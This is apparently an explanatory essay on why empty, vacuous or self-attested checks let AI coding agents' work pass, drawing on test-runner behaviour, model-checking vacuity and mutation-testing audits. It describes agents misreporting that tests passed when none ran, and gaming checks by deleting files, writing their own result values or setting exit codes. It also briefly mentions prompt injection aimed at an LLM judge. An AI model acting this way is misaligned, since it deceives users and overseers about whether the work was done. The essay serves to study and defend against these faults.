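# Weak Checks on the Work of AI Agents: How an Empty or Trivial Test Suite Can Pass

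## How an empty test suite can pass

An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files and run commands. A check is any procedure that returns pass or fail on the agent's work (some papers call it a "gate" or "verifier"), and it is weak if it can return a pass when the work is wrong. Agents that write software often finish a task by running a check. For code, this is often a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with an expected one. Users and other programs accept changes based on a pass.

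Suppose an online shop sometimes pays a refund twice when a customer presses the button twice. The owner asks an agent to fix the refund function, which is written in Go. The agent adds a line that checks whether the order already has a refund, and it plans a test named `TestRefundOnce` but never writes it. Later it runs `go test -run TestRefundOnce`, which runs only the tests whose names match the pattern. No name matches, so the command prints a line that begins with "ok" and ends with "[no tests to run]", and it exits with code zero, which signals success. The agent reports that it has fixed the double refund and that the tests pass.

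The shop is invented, but the command really does behave this way. According to a proposal in Go's issue tracker to change this behaviour, Go counts such a run as a pass and returns zero, with a warning that is easy to miss and that other tools may drop when they run the tests for the user.

The number is the exit code, which every program returns to whatever started it when it ends. By convention zero means success and anything else means some kind of trouble. The agent's claimed property, meaning what the agent or its user says is true of the finished work, is that the shop never pays a refund twice. A test of that property might look like this:

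```go
func TestRefundOnce(t *testing.T) {
    order := paidOrder(50)
    refund(order)
    refund(order)
    if got := moneyPaidOut(order); got != 50 {
        t.Errorf("paid out %d, want 50", got)
    }
}
```

The first three lines of the body set up an order and press the button twice. The condition after them is an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail when something is not as it should be. Here the assertion is also the test's oracle, the part that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. Other oracles include a second program that computes the same answer or a person who looks at the screen. In ordinary unit tests the assertion is the oracle, and *unittest*, the manual by Purcell, Drake and Hettinger for Python's built-in testing framework, describes the call to an assertion method as the crux of each test.

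### From the claimed property to the exit code

The zero exit code supports the agent's report only if several conditions hold. A test must exist that would fail if the shop paid twice. The command must select that test and run it on the code that the agent changed. The test runner, the program that finds and runs the tests and reports the outcome, must turn a failure into a nonzero exit code, and whatever started the runner must not discard that exit code. In the shop's case, the first condition fails because the agent never wrote the test. The zero would be no better as evidence if the test existed under the name `TestDoubleRefund`, because the command would not select it.

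Test selection depends on conventions that are easy to break by accident. Purcell and colleagues explain that, by default, Python's framework looks for files whose names match `test*.py` and, inside a test class, treats methods whose names start with `test` as tests. It skips a file named `refund_test.py` unless somebody supplies a different pattern. It also skips subdirectories without an `__init__.py` file, which marks a Python package, so one missing file (often an empty one) can remove a whole directory of tests from the suite.

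The runner can also run the right tests on the wrong code. Python's test discovery imports test files by package name, so if another copy of the package is installed globally, the import can come from that copy. The framework then warns the user and exits, unless the user gave the starting point as a package name instead of a path. In that case, it assumes that the location it imported from is the intended one. An agent could then edit one copy of the refund function while the tests run on the other copy and pass.

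People who package software for Linux distributions ran into this problem long before AI agents did, because they run the test suites of thousands of projects they did not write. In a reply quoted by Storchaka (2019) in *unittest: 0 tests pass means failure of the testsuite*, Matěj Cepl, who maintained Python packages for openSUSE, complained that packagers were blindly adding one standard test command to every build. If a project's tests were written for a different framework, the command could find none of them and still return zero, the code for success, "even though nothing has been tested".

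Test frameworks deliberately let a run end with a successful exit code in some cases where tests were skipped or failed. A programmer can mark a test to be skipped, such as one that needs Windows or a network connection. The Python manual shows a run in which the framework skips all four tests, and the output ends with "Ran 4 tests" and "OK (skipped=4)". Three of the test bodies never started, and the fourth stopped on finding that a resource it needed was missing. A programmer can also mark a test as an expected failure, and the framework then counts it as a success if it fails.

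Go allows something similar for a whole package. A package may define a function named `TestMain`, which controls the test run. If that function ends the program with code zero, `go test` prints "ok". A comment in the *test exit* script, one of Go's own tests, describes this as a common way to skip testing a package entirely. The same script requires `go test` to fail when an individual test ends the program early with code zero, so Go's developers did guard against this happening by accident.

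### What runners return when no test runs

Under the simplest rule for exit codes, a test runner returns zero if no test failed. If 200 tests ran, zero means that all 200 ran without a failure. If no tests ran, none could fail, so the runner also returns zero. Because the rule ignores how many tests ran, the caller can't tell these two cases apart from the exit code. A check that passes when the thing it should examine is absent or empty is a vacuous check.

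Some runners now also require at least one test (N > 0). According to *Exit codes*, a reference page for pytest, a widely used third-party Python runner, pytest returns 0 if it collected tests and all of them passed, 1 if some failed, and 5 if it collected none. Python's own runner added this condition in version 3.12, released in October 2023.

The case for that change appears in a thread on Python's discussion forum, *Unittest: Fail if zero tests were discovered*. In the opening post, a developer working on Debian, another Linux distribution, wrote that packages there quite commonly ran no tests because the test runner needed their exact location. If a project moved its tests between two versions, Debian's build could go from running the full suite to running nothing, and developers would find out only by searching the build logs. Another participant described a safeguard at his workplace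 that had caught test files in which developers had forgotten the final line that starts the tests. Such a file loads and defines its tests but doesn't run them.

A third participant had been bisecting (narrowing down the source of a problem step by step) with a tool that runs tests along the way. The old version of Python he was working on did not contain the test in question, but the tool treated this as a success, which led him to make mistakes in the search. His case is the closest of the three to an agent's situation because he continued from the result of a run that had tested nothing.

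Python's developers then had to decide what counts as empty. At first, the new rule also produced an error when the runner skipped every test in a file, which surprised users. One participant in the thread argued that finding no tests suggests a faulty configuration, while skipping every test is more likely to be intentional. The developers agreed and corrected the rule in *GH-113661*, explaining that code 5 was meant to reveal suites that the runner had never discovered, and a skipped test has at least been found. The *unittest* documentation now reserves code 5 for runs in which "no tests were run or skipped", so a suite that skips everything returns zero again.

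Go still exits with code zero when no tests run, and relies on printed text to show that none did. In 2014, that text was missing when the user had given a pattern that matched no tests. In *testing: go test -run should warn user if there are no tests to run*, guohouzuo (2014) showed a run with the pattern `DoesNotExist` that printed only "PASS" and "ok". A script in the Go project's tests now requires "[no tests to run]" on the "ok" line when this happens, and another requires "[no test files]" for a package without any. But when a user asks for benchmarks (speed measurements) with patterns that match neither a test nor a benchmark, Go's script for that case requires a plain "ok" without "[no tests to run]".

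| Runner | What happened | Exit code | Sign of the empty run in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest | It collected no tests | 5 | The code identifies the case |
| unittest before Python 3.12 | It found no tests | 0 | "Ran 0 tests" |
| unittest since Python 3.12 | It found no tests | 5 | "NO TESTS RAN" |
| unittest, after the correction | It skipped every test | 0 | "OK (skipped=4)", for four tests |
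| go test | The package has no test files | 0 | "[no test files]" |
| go test | The `-run` pattern matches no test | 0 | "[no tests to run]" |
| go test | The patterns match no test and no benchmark | 0 | None |
| go test | `TestMain` ends the program with zero | 0 | None by default |

An empty run can hide other mistakes too. One Go user typed `-fastfail` instead of `-failfast` in a directory without tests. The compiled test program normally rejects unknown options like this, but with no tests there was no such program to run. The command returned zero, and the only hint was the message "[no test files]".

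There are good reasons to treat an empty run as harmless. A large Go project has many packages, some without tests, and a command that covers the whole project would be of little use if each of those made it fail. When Python 3.12 arrived, Debian's build tool for Python packages at first ignored code 5 so that the new version would not break hundreds of builds at once. Rivera (2024), in *Re: Bug#1024971*, describes a trial in which he stopped ignoring it. Of 6,440 packages, 1,483 failed to build, and the logs of 1,124 (about 17 percent of all packages in the trial) contained the words "NO TESTS RAN". Those 1,124 packages had all been passing a test step that ran no tests.

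Replying in the same thread, Julian (2024) guessed that most of the 1,124 packages have no tests at all and that the build tool was simply trying its default framework on them, so the figure should not be read as a count of lost test suites. Nobody in the exchange had counted how many of the packages had tests. The number is uncertain because for years the builds had recorded the same success for a project without tests and for a project whose tests had gone missing.

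The proposed fixes carried the same risk. A maintainer could turn off the test step for a package, but Rivera noted that if the project later added tests, nothing would run them. Debian could instead run the framework strictly only for packages that ask for it. Rivera's version would still try to run the other packages' tests and accept an empty result. Julian liked the idea but understood it to mean that Debian would stop running tests for every package that relies on the default until its maintainer opted in. A separate exit code for an empty test suite doesn't settle such questions, but it lets the caller treat "none found" differently from "some failed". Debian could then tolerate missing tests during the transition without also tolerating failed ones.

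### When the list of checks is empty

An agent often has several checks to run, and something has to decide which ones. The resulting list of checks can be empty, just as a test suite can. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes a tutorial on building a coding agent. Its lesson *Verification Contract* contains a function, `discoverGates`, that makes the list. The function opens `package.json`, the file in which a JavaScript project declares its commands, and looks for entries for type checking, linting (a search for suspicious style), testing and building. It then returns a list of the corresponding commands.

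If anything goes wrong while the function reads the file, it returns an empty list. The lesson says that when the file is missing or unreadable, "the agent runs no gates", and describes this as better than running gates that do not exist. It does not discuss the code's other consequences. A stray comma in the file also produces an empty list, because the same error handler catches parsing failures. The refund project gets an empty list too, however many tests it contains, because it is in Go and would normally have no `package.json`. The function therefore returns the same value whether a project has no checks or the function could not find out, much as one exit code can cover both "no failures" and "nothing examined". Even a non-empty list does not guarantee a meaningful test, because the function only looks at whether a test entry exists and would accept one that prints a greeting and stops.

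The effect of an empty list depends on the code that uses it. If a supervising program accepted the work whenever every command on the list returned zero, an empty list would meet that condition automatically, and the program would accept anything. Vercel's tutorial instead adds a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that no verification commands were discovered, tells the agent not to claim that tests pass without running them, and expects it to report that verification was limited. This design is better because the lack of checks stays visible, but it relies on the model to follow the instructions. The tutorial acknowledges that an agent with a perfect list may still say that all tests pass when it has run none, and that the protection comes from the wording of the instructions, not from the discovery code.

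A stricter check requires positive evidence that tests ran. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a check to agents that set up software environments by installing whatever a project needs to run its tests. Exit codes are a poor guide to success here, because a half-finished installation may leave a test runner that starts, finds no tests and returns zero. EnvPilot judges a setup by "test lifecycle completeness rather than simple exit codes". By that standard, a run that found no tests should count as a failed setup, whatever its exit code.

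The rule suits the 112 GitHub instances, in nine programming languages, on which Chen and colleagues evaluate. Every instance contains executable tests, so an empty run always means that something went wrong. Debian could not assume that all of its 6,440 packages had tests. The stricter rule also has a drawback in EnvPilot, where the judge is a language model and can make mistakes that comparing the test count with zero would avoid. Where a runner prints or returns the number of tests, a condition on that number does part of the same check with less computation.

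### Empty suites, missing oracles and mismatched checks

Counting tests would have caught the agent in the shop. It would not catch every worthless pass, and the refund function can show why.

Suppose the agent does write `TestRefundOnce` but leaves out the assertion at the end. The test creates an order, calls the refund function twice and stops. The runner reports that 1 out of 1 tests passed and returns zero. The suite has no useful oracle, so the test would pass whether the shop paid out 50, 100 or 5,000. A crash in the refund function would still make it fail. An assertion that only requires the amount paid out to be more than zero is nearly as weak as no assertion.

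Or suppose the agent writes a sound test with a precise assertion that the shop refuses to refund an order the customer never paid for. That test could fail for a good reason, but it checks a different kind of behaviour from the one in the agent's report, so it is a mismatched check. Other checks are even less related to the reported behaviour, such as a command that confirms that the edited file exists, or a build that shows only that the code compiles. If a JavaScript version of the shop had a linter and no tests, Vercel's function would return a list with one entry and the linter would pass, but nothing would have called the refund function.

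The three faults need different remedies. A program can detect an empty suite by counting the tests that ran, without understanding any of them. To find a missing oracle, somebody has to read the test, or break the refund function on purpose and see whether the test fails. A test can pass both checks and still be mismatched, because it may be an excellent test of something else. To find a mismatch, somebody has to compare what the test examines with what the agent claimed. Some operators also restrict which commands may count as a check, but approving `go test` does not determine which tests it will find.

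## When a passing check counts as evidence

A pass supports an agent's claim only to the extent that wrong work would have failed. Two error rates describe how well a check separates wrong work from correct work. The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong work that the check passes. The false-reject rate, β, is the share of correct work that it fails. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define both as conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

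```
α = P(pass | the work is wrong)
β = P(fail | the work is correct)
```

Either rate alone is easy to bring to zero, since a check that fails everything has α = 0 and one that passes everything has β = 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore want any report on a check to include both rates. An empty test suite has β = 0 and α = 1 in a language whose test runner returns exit code zero when it finds no tests.

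Both rates depend on the work as well as on the check. A test for double refunds may catch most of the mistakes programmers make in a refund function. It will catch far fewer in the work of an agent that ran the same test while writing the code and fixed whatever failed, because the remaining mistakes are mostly ones the test misses. A rate measured on one collection of work may not hold for another.

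### How much a pass should change belief

Suppose that 60% of an agent's fixes are correct and that the check passes 98% of the correct ones, so β is 2%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fix is correct once it has passed:

```
                            P(correct) × (1 − β)
P(correct | pass) = ─────────────────────────────────────
                    P(correct) × (1 − β) + P(wrong) × α
```

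The rule is easier to follow with whole numbers. Out of 1,000 fixes, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong.

| Check | α | Correct fixes that pass | Wrong fixes that pass | Share of passing fixes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suite | 5% | 588 | 20 | 97% |
| Weak suite | 80% | 588 | 320 | 65% |
| Empty suite | 100% | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Passing runs of the strong, weak and empty suites all end with the same exit code, but they should affect a user's confidence differently. If a user was 60% confident that the refund fix was correct, a pass from the strong suite should raise that confidence to about 97%, and a pass from the weak suite should raise it to about 65%. A pass from the empty suite should leave it at 60%.

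A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − β)/α, the pass rate of correct work divided by the pass rate of wrong work. This ratio is 19.6 for the strong suite, about 1.2 for the weak one and exactly 1 for the empty one. Because α is in the denominator, it affects the value of a pass much more than β does. If the strong suite never rejected correct work, the 97% figure would hardly change, but if its α fell from 5% to 1%, the figure would rise above 99%.

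The weak suite fails 80 of the 400 wrong fixes and only 12 of the 600 correct ones, so a fix that fails it has a 13% chance of being correct. A developer who has seen such a suite catch real bugs has good reason to take its failures seriously, but that experience is little evidence that a fix that passes is correct.

The percentages here are invented, and a user rarely has real ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that they found no published measurement of the false-accept rate of a hand-written check of this kind.

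### Choosing which check to report, and trying again

Now suppose the agent has several checks available and may report whichever one passes. Wrong work then gets through unless every check fails it. If there are k checks, each with false-accept rate a, and their errors are independent, all of them fail a wrong piece of work with probability (1 − a)^k. The false-accept rate of the whole procedure is

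```
1 − (1 − a)^k
```

With a = 0.1 and k = 5, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. In the example where 60% of the work is correct, a pass from one such check would raise belief that the work is correct to 94%, while a pass from a check chosen freely from five would raise it to only 79%.

If the checks have different false-accept rates, the procedure's rate becomes 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ). An empty suite has a rate of 1, so its factor is zero and the procedure's false-accept rate is 100%, however good the other checks are. A user who is told only that "the check passed" learns nothing about whether the work is correct if one of the available checks was `go test` with a pattern that matches no test.

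Naming the check that passed helps, but the user also needs to know about the checks that failed. Suppose the agent tries the checks in a fixed order and stops at the first pass. If the first check passes, the result is as good evidence as it would be if the agent had only that check, but if the agent reports a pass on the fifth, four others have failed, which is strong evidence that the work is wrong.

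Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Many systems send an agent back to work after a failure and run the same check on the new version, and Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that false accepts compound over these attempts. Suppose the agent can solve 600 of 1,000 tasks and cannot solve the other 400, and the strong suite, with its α of 5%, is run on up to ten versions of each. If the errors are independent across versions, 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of the impossible tasks eventually pass. That gives 160 wrong results alongside 600 correct ones, so a passing result is correct 79% of the time instead of 97%.

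Real attempts are not independent. If an agent submits the same file twice to a deterministic check, it gets the same result twice. If it reads the error message, it may find the real fault, or it may change only what the check examines. The calculation still shows why the report should include the number of attempts.

### Requiring a second check to pass as well

The opposite policy is to accept work only if two checks both pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a second check in this way cannot raise the false-accept rate or lower the false-reject rate. In a fixed collection of work, any wrong piece that passes both checks also passes the original, so the pair cannot accept more wrong pieces than the original check alone. Every correct piece that fails the original check also fails the pair, and the second check may reject more correct pieces.

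The proof holds regardless of the quality of the added check. This is useful when that check is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict, since nobody can guarantee how such a judge will behave. Somebody might plant text in the work to persuade the judge to pass it (a prompt injection), but the work would still have to pass the test suite. If passing either check were enough, the inequalities would reverse, and work that failed the tests could be accepted because the judge passed it. The software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built therefore allows checks to be combined only by requiring all of them to pass.

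Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong fixes and 90% of correct ones, and its errors are independent of the strong suite's. If a fix must pass both, the combined check has an α of 1.5% and a β of about 12%. Of the 1,000 fixes, 6 wrong ones now get through instead of 20, but 59 more correct ones fail. Whether the judge is worth adding depends on how much harm a wrong refund function does compared with another round of work.

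The theorem concerns the share of wrong work that passes, but users mostly care about the share of passing work that is wrong, which can rise even when the first share does not. For example, adding a judge that passed every wrong fix and failed half of the correct ones would leave α at 5%. Only 294 correct fixes would then pass alongside the 20 wrong ones, and belief that a passing fix is correct would drop from 97% to 94%. An added check strengthens the evidence from a pass only if, among the work that the original check passes, it fails a larger share of the wrong work than of the correct work.

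### When checks make the same mistakes

Assuming that the checks are independent is convenient but often wrong. The table shows how much this assumption matters for five checks that each have an α of 10%.

| How the checks' misses relate | False-accept rate if any one pass is enough | False-accept rate if all five must pass |
|---|---|---|
| All five miss the same wrong work | 10% | 10% |
| The misses are independent | 41% | 0.001% |
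| No two checks miss the same wrong work | 50% | 0% |

When checks tend to miss the same faults, letting the agent choose which one to pass does less harm, because another check with the same blind spot gives the agent no new way to pass faulty work. But requiring every check then loses most of its benefit. If five test files all assume that a refund arrives as a single request, all five will miss a fault that appears only when two requests arrive together.

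An agent's mistakes in the code can also be correlated with its mistakes in the check. Suppose the agent misreads the task and thinks the shop must block a second refund only on the same day. It writes the function that way, then writes a test that presses the refund button twice in one afternoon. The test's false-accept rate for this mistake is 100%, no matter how well the test would catch other programmers' mistakes.

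Keeping the checker's files out of the agent's reach doesn't solve this. Bhardwaj and colleagues require the worker and the check to be separate objects, forbid the worker to write to the check, and withhold the worker's account of its work from the check. They call this structural independence and distinguish it from statistical independence, which it does not provide. Their theorems all still hold if the same model wrote the check and then the work, but a user would be wrong to trust the result as if a second person had reviewed it.

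### Vacuity in logic and model checking

An empty test suite can pass because the statement "every test passed" is true when there are no tests. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

Engineers who verify hardware met the same problem in model checking, a method in which a program takes a model of a system and a specification and determines whether every possible execution satisfies the specification. A standard example is the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request:

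```
G(request → F grant)
```

G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is false only when its condition holds and its consequence doesn't. If the modelled system never issues a request, the requirement that every request is eventually granted is therefore true, even if the circuit that should issue grants is missing. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with the first formal definition of this problem, from 1994. They call it antecedent failure when a requirement of the form "always, if p then q" is checked on a model in which p can never hold.

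Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, wrote that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. *Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, quotes a passage saying that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. The 20% figure summarises one group's experience with early runs on hardware, so it is not an estimate for software tests, but it does show that even specialists often got vacuous passes.

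Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification*, notes that a model checker can return a counterexample when it finds a violation, but most tools return no further information when they find none. An engineer can therefore study a failure step by step, but gets little warning when a check passes for a trivial reason.

Beer and colleagues proposed testing whether each part of the specification affects the result. A part has no effect if the system still satisfies the specification however that part is changed, and a pass is vacuous if the specification contains such a part. When each part occurs only once, it is enough to test the replacement that is hardest to satisfy. In the example, replacing "grant" with "false" turns the requirement into "there is never a request". If the system also satisfies that, the original pass provides no evidence about grants. Replacing "request" with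 "true" gives "grants keep coming, whatever happens". If the system satisfies that, its requests did not affect the original pass.

Checking whether a property passes vacuously takes a moderate amount of computation. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, restates a theorem that bounds the time by that of one model-checking run multiplied by the length of the formula. The problem is harder when the same part of the formula occurs several times. Researchers also disagree about how to define vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* reports that under the definition based on replacing parts of the text, some reasonable specifications count as vacuous, and the result can change after a change to the model that is unrelated to the property.

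### Vacuity in test suites

Ball and Kupferman applied the idea to testing, where a pass can be vacuous in two ways. Under strong vacuity, part of the specification has no effect on any execution of the system, so the system or the specification needs another look. Under weak vacuity, part of the specification has no effect on the tests that were run. This may be a sign of strong vacuity, or the suite may need more tests.

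The double refund example can illustrate weak vacuity. Suppose the shop has a checking function that runs after every refund in the test suite and contains the rule "if the order already had a refund, this call must pay out nothing". If no test refunds the same order twice, the condition is never true, so the rule is always satisfied. A pass is then no evidence about double refunds, even though the suite has tests and the rule is correct.

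Ball and Kupferman suggest marking each branch of the checking function as the tests execute it. Any branch without a mark at the end is one that the pass did not depend on. This is different from measuring how much of the program the tests executed, as their example of a faulty sorting procedure shows. The procedure compares the first two numbers of a list, outputs the smaller and continues with the larger and the rest of the list. It correctly sorts 4, 1, 2, 3 and also 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, and those two lists are enough to execute every branch of the procedure. Yet it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. (The paper gives 3, 1, 2 as a list on which the procedure fails, but the published code sorts that one correctly.)

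The checking function compares the input with the output. Suppose it has a separate branch for outputs in which the input's first and last numbers have swapped places. Neither test list reaches that branch. A tester who tries to reach it will pick a list that starts with its largest number and ends with its smallest, and the procedure cannot sort any such list of three or more numbers. The method depends on that branch, though, and a checking function with a different structure might have no unmarked branch to reveal the gap.

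*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) sets out axioms for adequacy criteria, the rules for deciding when a program has been tested enough. One axiom is that an empty test suite is not adequate for any program. Accepting an empty suite would amount to assuming that the program is correct. It would also make every suite adequate, if adding tests can never make an adequate suite inadequate.

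Pytest applies much the same principle by returning a separate exit code for an empty run. The axiom sets only a minimum, because a suite whose only test asserts that 1 equals 1 is not empty and so is not ruled out. Weyuker's full set of axioms was more demanding, and only two of the five published criteria she examined satisfied all of them.

### Checks that pass when the work is gone

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn vacuity into a statement about agents. Let P be the condition that a check applies to the files the agent is responsible for, and let ∅ be the state in which those files are absent or empty. The check is vacuous if P(∅) is true. They prove that for any vacuous check there is an agent that passes at the first attempt without doing any part of the task:

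1. Take the agent that deletes its files. It may write to them, so it breaks no access rule.
2. The files are now in state ∅.
3. P(∅) is true, so the check passes.

One check could be passed by an empty ledger, a fault that the people who wrote it found while auditing a catalogue of checks. The task was to repair a ledger whose transactions did not add up. The check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions that could lack a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced the ban.

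The proof shows that an agent that deletes things would pass, but not how often real agents do this. The ledger check could still catch a ledger that is present but doesn't balance, so its false-accept rate could be low for agents that leave the rows alone. An empty test suite is worse because it passes whatever the agent does. But an agent that is free to choose how to get a pass can always get one from a vacuous check.

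Reading such a check line by line rarely reveals the fault, because each condition is a correct statement of what the user wants. The trouble comes from the word "every". Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two common forms in test code, which might look like this for the shop:

```python
for order in refunded_orders:
    assert paid_out(order) == order.price

bad = [o for o in refunded_orders if paid_out(o) != o.price]
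assert not bad
```

If `refunded_orders` is empty, the loop never reaches its assertion. The second form does execute an assertion, but the list of bad orders is empty because there were no orders to inspect. Counting executed assertions would reveal only the first fault.

The fix is to require that the item being checked exists before checking anything else about it or, where the right amount is known, to require at least that much. Bhardwaj and colleagues' corrected ledger check requires the original transaction identifiers to be present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward rows. If the minimum is too high, the check will reject correct work, as when it requires 20 refunded orders on a day with only 12.

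A check can also skip its comparison even when no file is missing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) uses a wider definition, calling a pass vacuous if the verifier accepts even though an intended comparison was absent, bypassed or not carried out in substance. Hill's verifier recomputed the headline numbers in a set of published results and compared them with the declared ones, but it skipped any value that was not stored as a number. It would therefore accept a bundle in which somebody had changed a declared 3 to the text "9999". Requiring the file to exist would not have caught the change, because the file was there and had content.

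### Checks that take their answer from the agent

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check on a subject s as Q(f(s)), where the function f extracts a value from s and the criterion Q decides whether that value is acceptable. The check is self-attested if s can set the value of f(s) whether or not the property being checked holds.

Such a check is unsound because a subject that lacks the property can pass it by supplying any value that Q accepts. The proof assumes only that Q accepts some value, which is true of any check that can pass.

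Suppose the shop's check reads a file named `result.json` and requires the entry `double_refunds` to be exactly zero. If the agent writes that file, it can meet even this strict criterion by entering zero without running the refund function. Requiring the file to exist, contain more entries or follow a particular format wouldn't help, because the agent can meet those requirements too. The check has to get the number from a source the agent does not control, such as the payment provider's record of money sent.

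The definition concerns control, so it also covers honest mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test for a program that installs a software package. The test replaced the Python interpreter with a stand-in that reported success for every installation. On many systems the real interpreter blocks this kind of installation, so the program failed for users while its test passed. A fake payment provider that accepts every request could hide a similar fault in the refund function.

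Even the exit code can be the agent's own report of success. If the agent is allowed to edit a Go package's `TestMain` function, it can set the exit code that the calling program uses to decide whether the tests passed.

This fault is hard to spot in the checking code because reading a value from the agent's file looks much like reading one from the provider's record. A reviewer has to trace each value back to whoever can write it.

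### Would the check have failed?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has proposed a requirement that fits all of these cases. She argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that probably would have exposed the claim as false if it were false. By this standard, a passing check on an agent's work is good evidence for a claim only if the check would probably have failed had the claim been false.

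Severity requires 1 − α to be high for the ways in which the claim could be false. Unlike the Bayesian calculation, it does not depend on how much of the agent's work is correct. Suppose 99% of an agent's fixes are correct. After the next fix passes an empty suite, a user can reasonably be 99% confident in it, but that confidence comes entirely from the agent's record, and the claim that the fix is correct has not passed a severe test.

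Hill makes a similar point about software that looks for faults. A report that it found none is informative only if someone has separately shown that it can detect them. Breaking the refund function on purpose would show whether the shop's test can, and mutation testing builds on the same idea.

The requirement applies to the whole procedure that led to the report. A test with an α of 10% is fairly severe if the agent runs it once on finished work. It is much less severe if the agent may choose it from among five tests, or may submit new versions until one passes.

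Severity also depends on the exact claim. `TestRefundOnce` calls the refund function, waits for it to finish and calls it again. If the function had no protection against a second call, the test would almost certainly fail, so a pass is good evidence that the shop pays only once when requests arrive one after the other. But the agent claimed that the shop never pays a refund twice. If two requests arrived at the same moment, the function could check the order for both before recording either refund, and the shop would pay twice. The test would still pass, because it never makes two calls at once.

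## Audits of checks in working systems

Mutation testing evaluates a check by running it on deliberately broken work. Programmers have used it on test suites since the late 1970s, and several groups have applied it or a similar method to the checks that judge AI agents.

### Breaking the work on purpose

Suppose the shop's developers have finished the refund function and have also dealt with two requests that arrive at the same moment:

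```go
func refund(order *Order) {
    order.Lock()
    defer order.Unlock()
    if order.Refunded {
        return
    }
    pay(order.Customer, order.Price)
    order.Refunded = true
}
```

The lock makes a second call for the same order wait until the first has finished. To find out how good `TestRefundOnce` is, a tester does the following:

1. Start from work that is correct and that the check passes.
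2. Make a copy with one deliberate defect, called a mutant.
3. Run the check on the mutant. If the check fails, it noticed the defect.
4. Repeat with other defects, then divide the number of mutants that passed by the number tried.

| Deliberate defect | `TestRefundOnce` | The same test without its assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the early return | Fails (100 paid out) | Passes |
| Never set `Refunded` | Fails (100 paid out) | Passes |
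| Pay half the price | Fails (25 paid out) | Passes |
| Remove both lock lines | Passes | Passes |

For this collection of defects, the estimated false-accept rate is 25% for the full test and 100% for the one without an assertion. The mutant that passed the full test also shows that a test making two calls at once is missing. Running the check on harmless edits, such as a renamed variable, gives an estimate of the false-reject rate in the same way.

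Some edits that look like defects don't change the code's behavior. If the tester replaces `order.Refunded` with `order.Refunded == true`, the function behaves the same, so no test can detect the edit. Counting this equivalent mutant as a miss would make the test look worse than it is. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers usually compare the surviving mutants with the specification and exclude the harmless ones.

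Bhardwaj and colleagues label each mutant by the kind of edit, before any check runs. They point out that excluding every mutant the check passed would automate this step but also remove every miss, so the measured false-accept rate would be zero for any check. The labels can still be wrong. In one of their tests, an agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that it had broken the invoice. The two numbers are equal, so the check was right to pass the file.

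### A catalogue of 69 agent tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues used mutants to audit the checks in their own catalogue of 69 agent tasks, drawn from law, finance, medicine, software and other fields. Each task supplies files with a planted defect, a prompt that states the requirement, and a check. The main measurement covers 57 of the tasks. The researchers give reasons for excluding 11 others, such as a dependence on outside tools or a requirement about how two files relate, leaving one task unaccounted for.

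Most of the files in these tasks are data or documents, so the audit could not rely on edits to program code. Its three destructive edits were emptying a file, replacing the content with blank space, and replacing the content with filler text. Applying these edits to work that the check had already accepted produced 171 defective mutants, an average of three per task. Another 62 mutants contained harmless edits.

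People who write a check and also choose the defects used to test it tend to choose defects they had in mind when they wrote the check. The audit therefore included a test that stops the build if the program that makes mutants imports a check, reads its source code, chooses edits by task name or starts another program. This prevents the checks from directly influencing the program's choice of edits, but the same people wrote the tasks, the checks and the edits, and no such test can detect whether they remembered the checks when they wrote the edits.

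Five AI agents wrote a second group of mutants. Each agent saw a task's prompt, description and finished work, but not the check, and had to write an edit that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its purpose. The agents produced 38 mutants for 10 tasks, including tasks where the requirement concerns two files.

The audit found 47 defects in checks that had passed review and that users already had. The authors call all 47 vacuous, but their breakdown is more mixed:

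| What the check did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Accepted a defective mutant | 20 |
| Still accepted one after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported a rejection as "could not run" | 11 |
| Rejected correct work | 2 |

Only the 34 defects in the first two rows are wrong passes. One check can have several defects, so the total of 47 is not a failure rate for the 57 checks. The check that looks for a test for every program module had four. An earlier preprint gave the total as 65, a number from the release notes that nobody could reproduce from the code. Readers can recount the 47 defects in the project's regression tests.

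### Checks that found nothing to examine

The first version of the measuring program had a similar fault. It could locate only checks that were standalone commands, so it covered 34 tasks and left out those that used a test suite or a data schema. The missing tasks did not appear as errors or exclusions. A safeguard against unexplained exclusions missed the same tasks because it located checks in the same way.

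One of the hidden checks was the ledger check described earlier, which an empty ledger passes. The catalogue had contained it for three releases.

A check for invented legal citations failed in a less obvious way. Court decisions appear in published series called reporters, and a citation gives the volume, the reporter's abbreviation and the page. The check worked in four steps:

1. Read a reference file of known reporters.
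2. Build a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file.
3. Find every citation in the document that matches the pattern.
4. Compare each match with the reference file, and fail if any is invalid.

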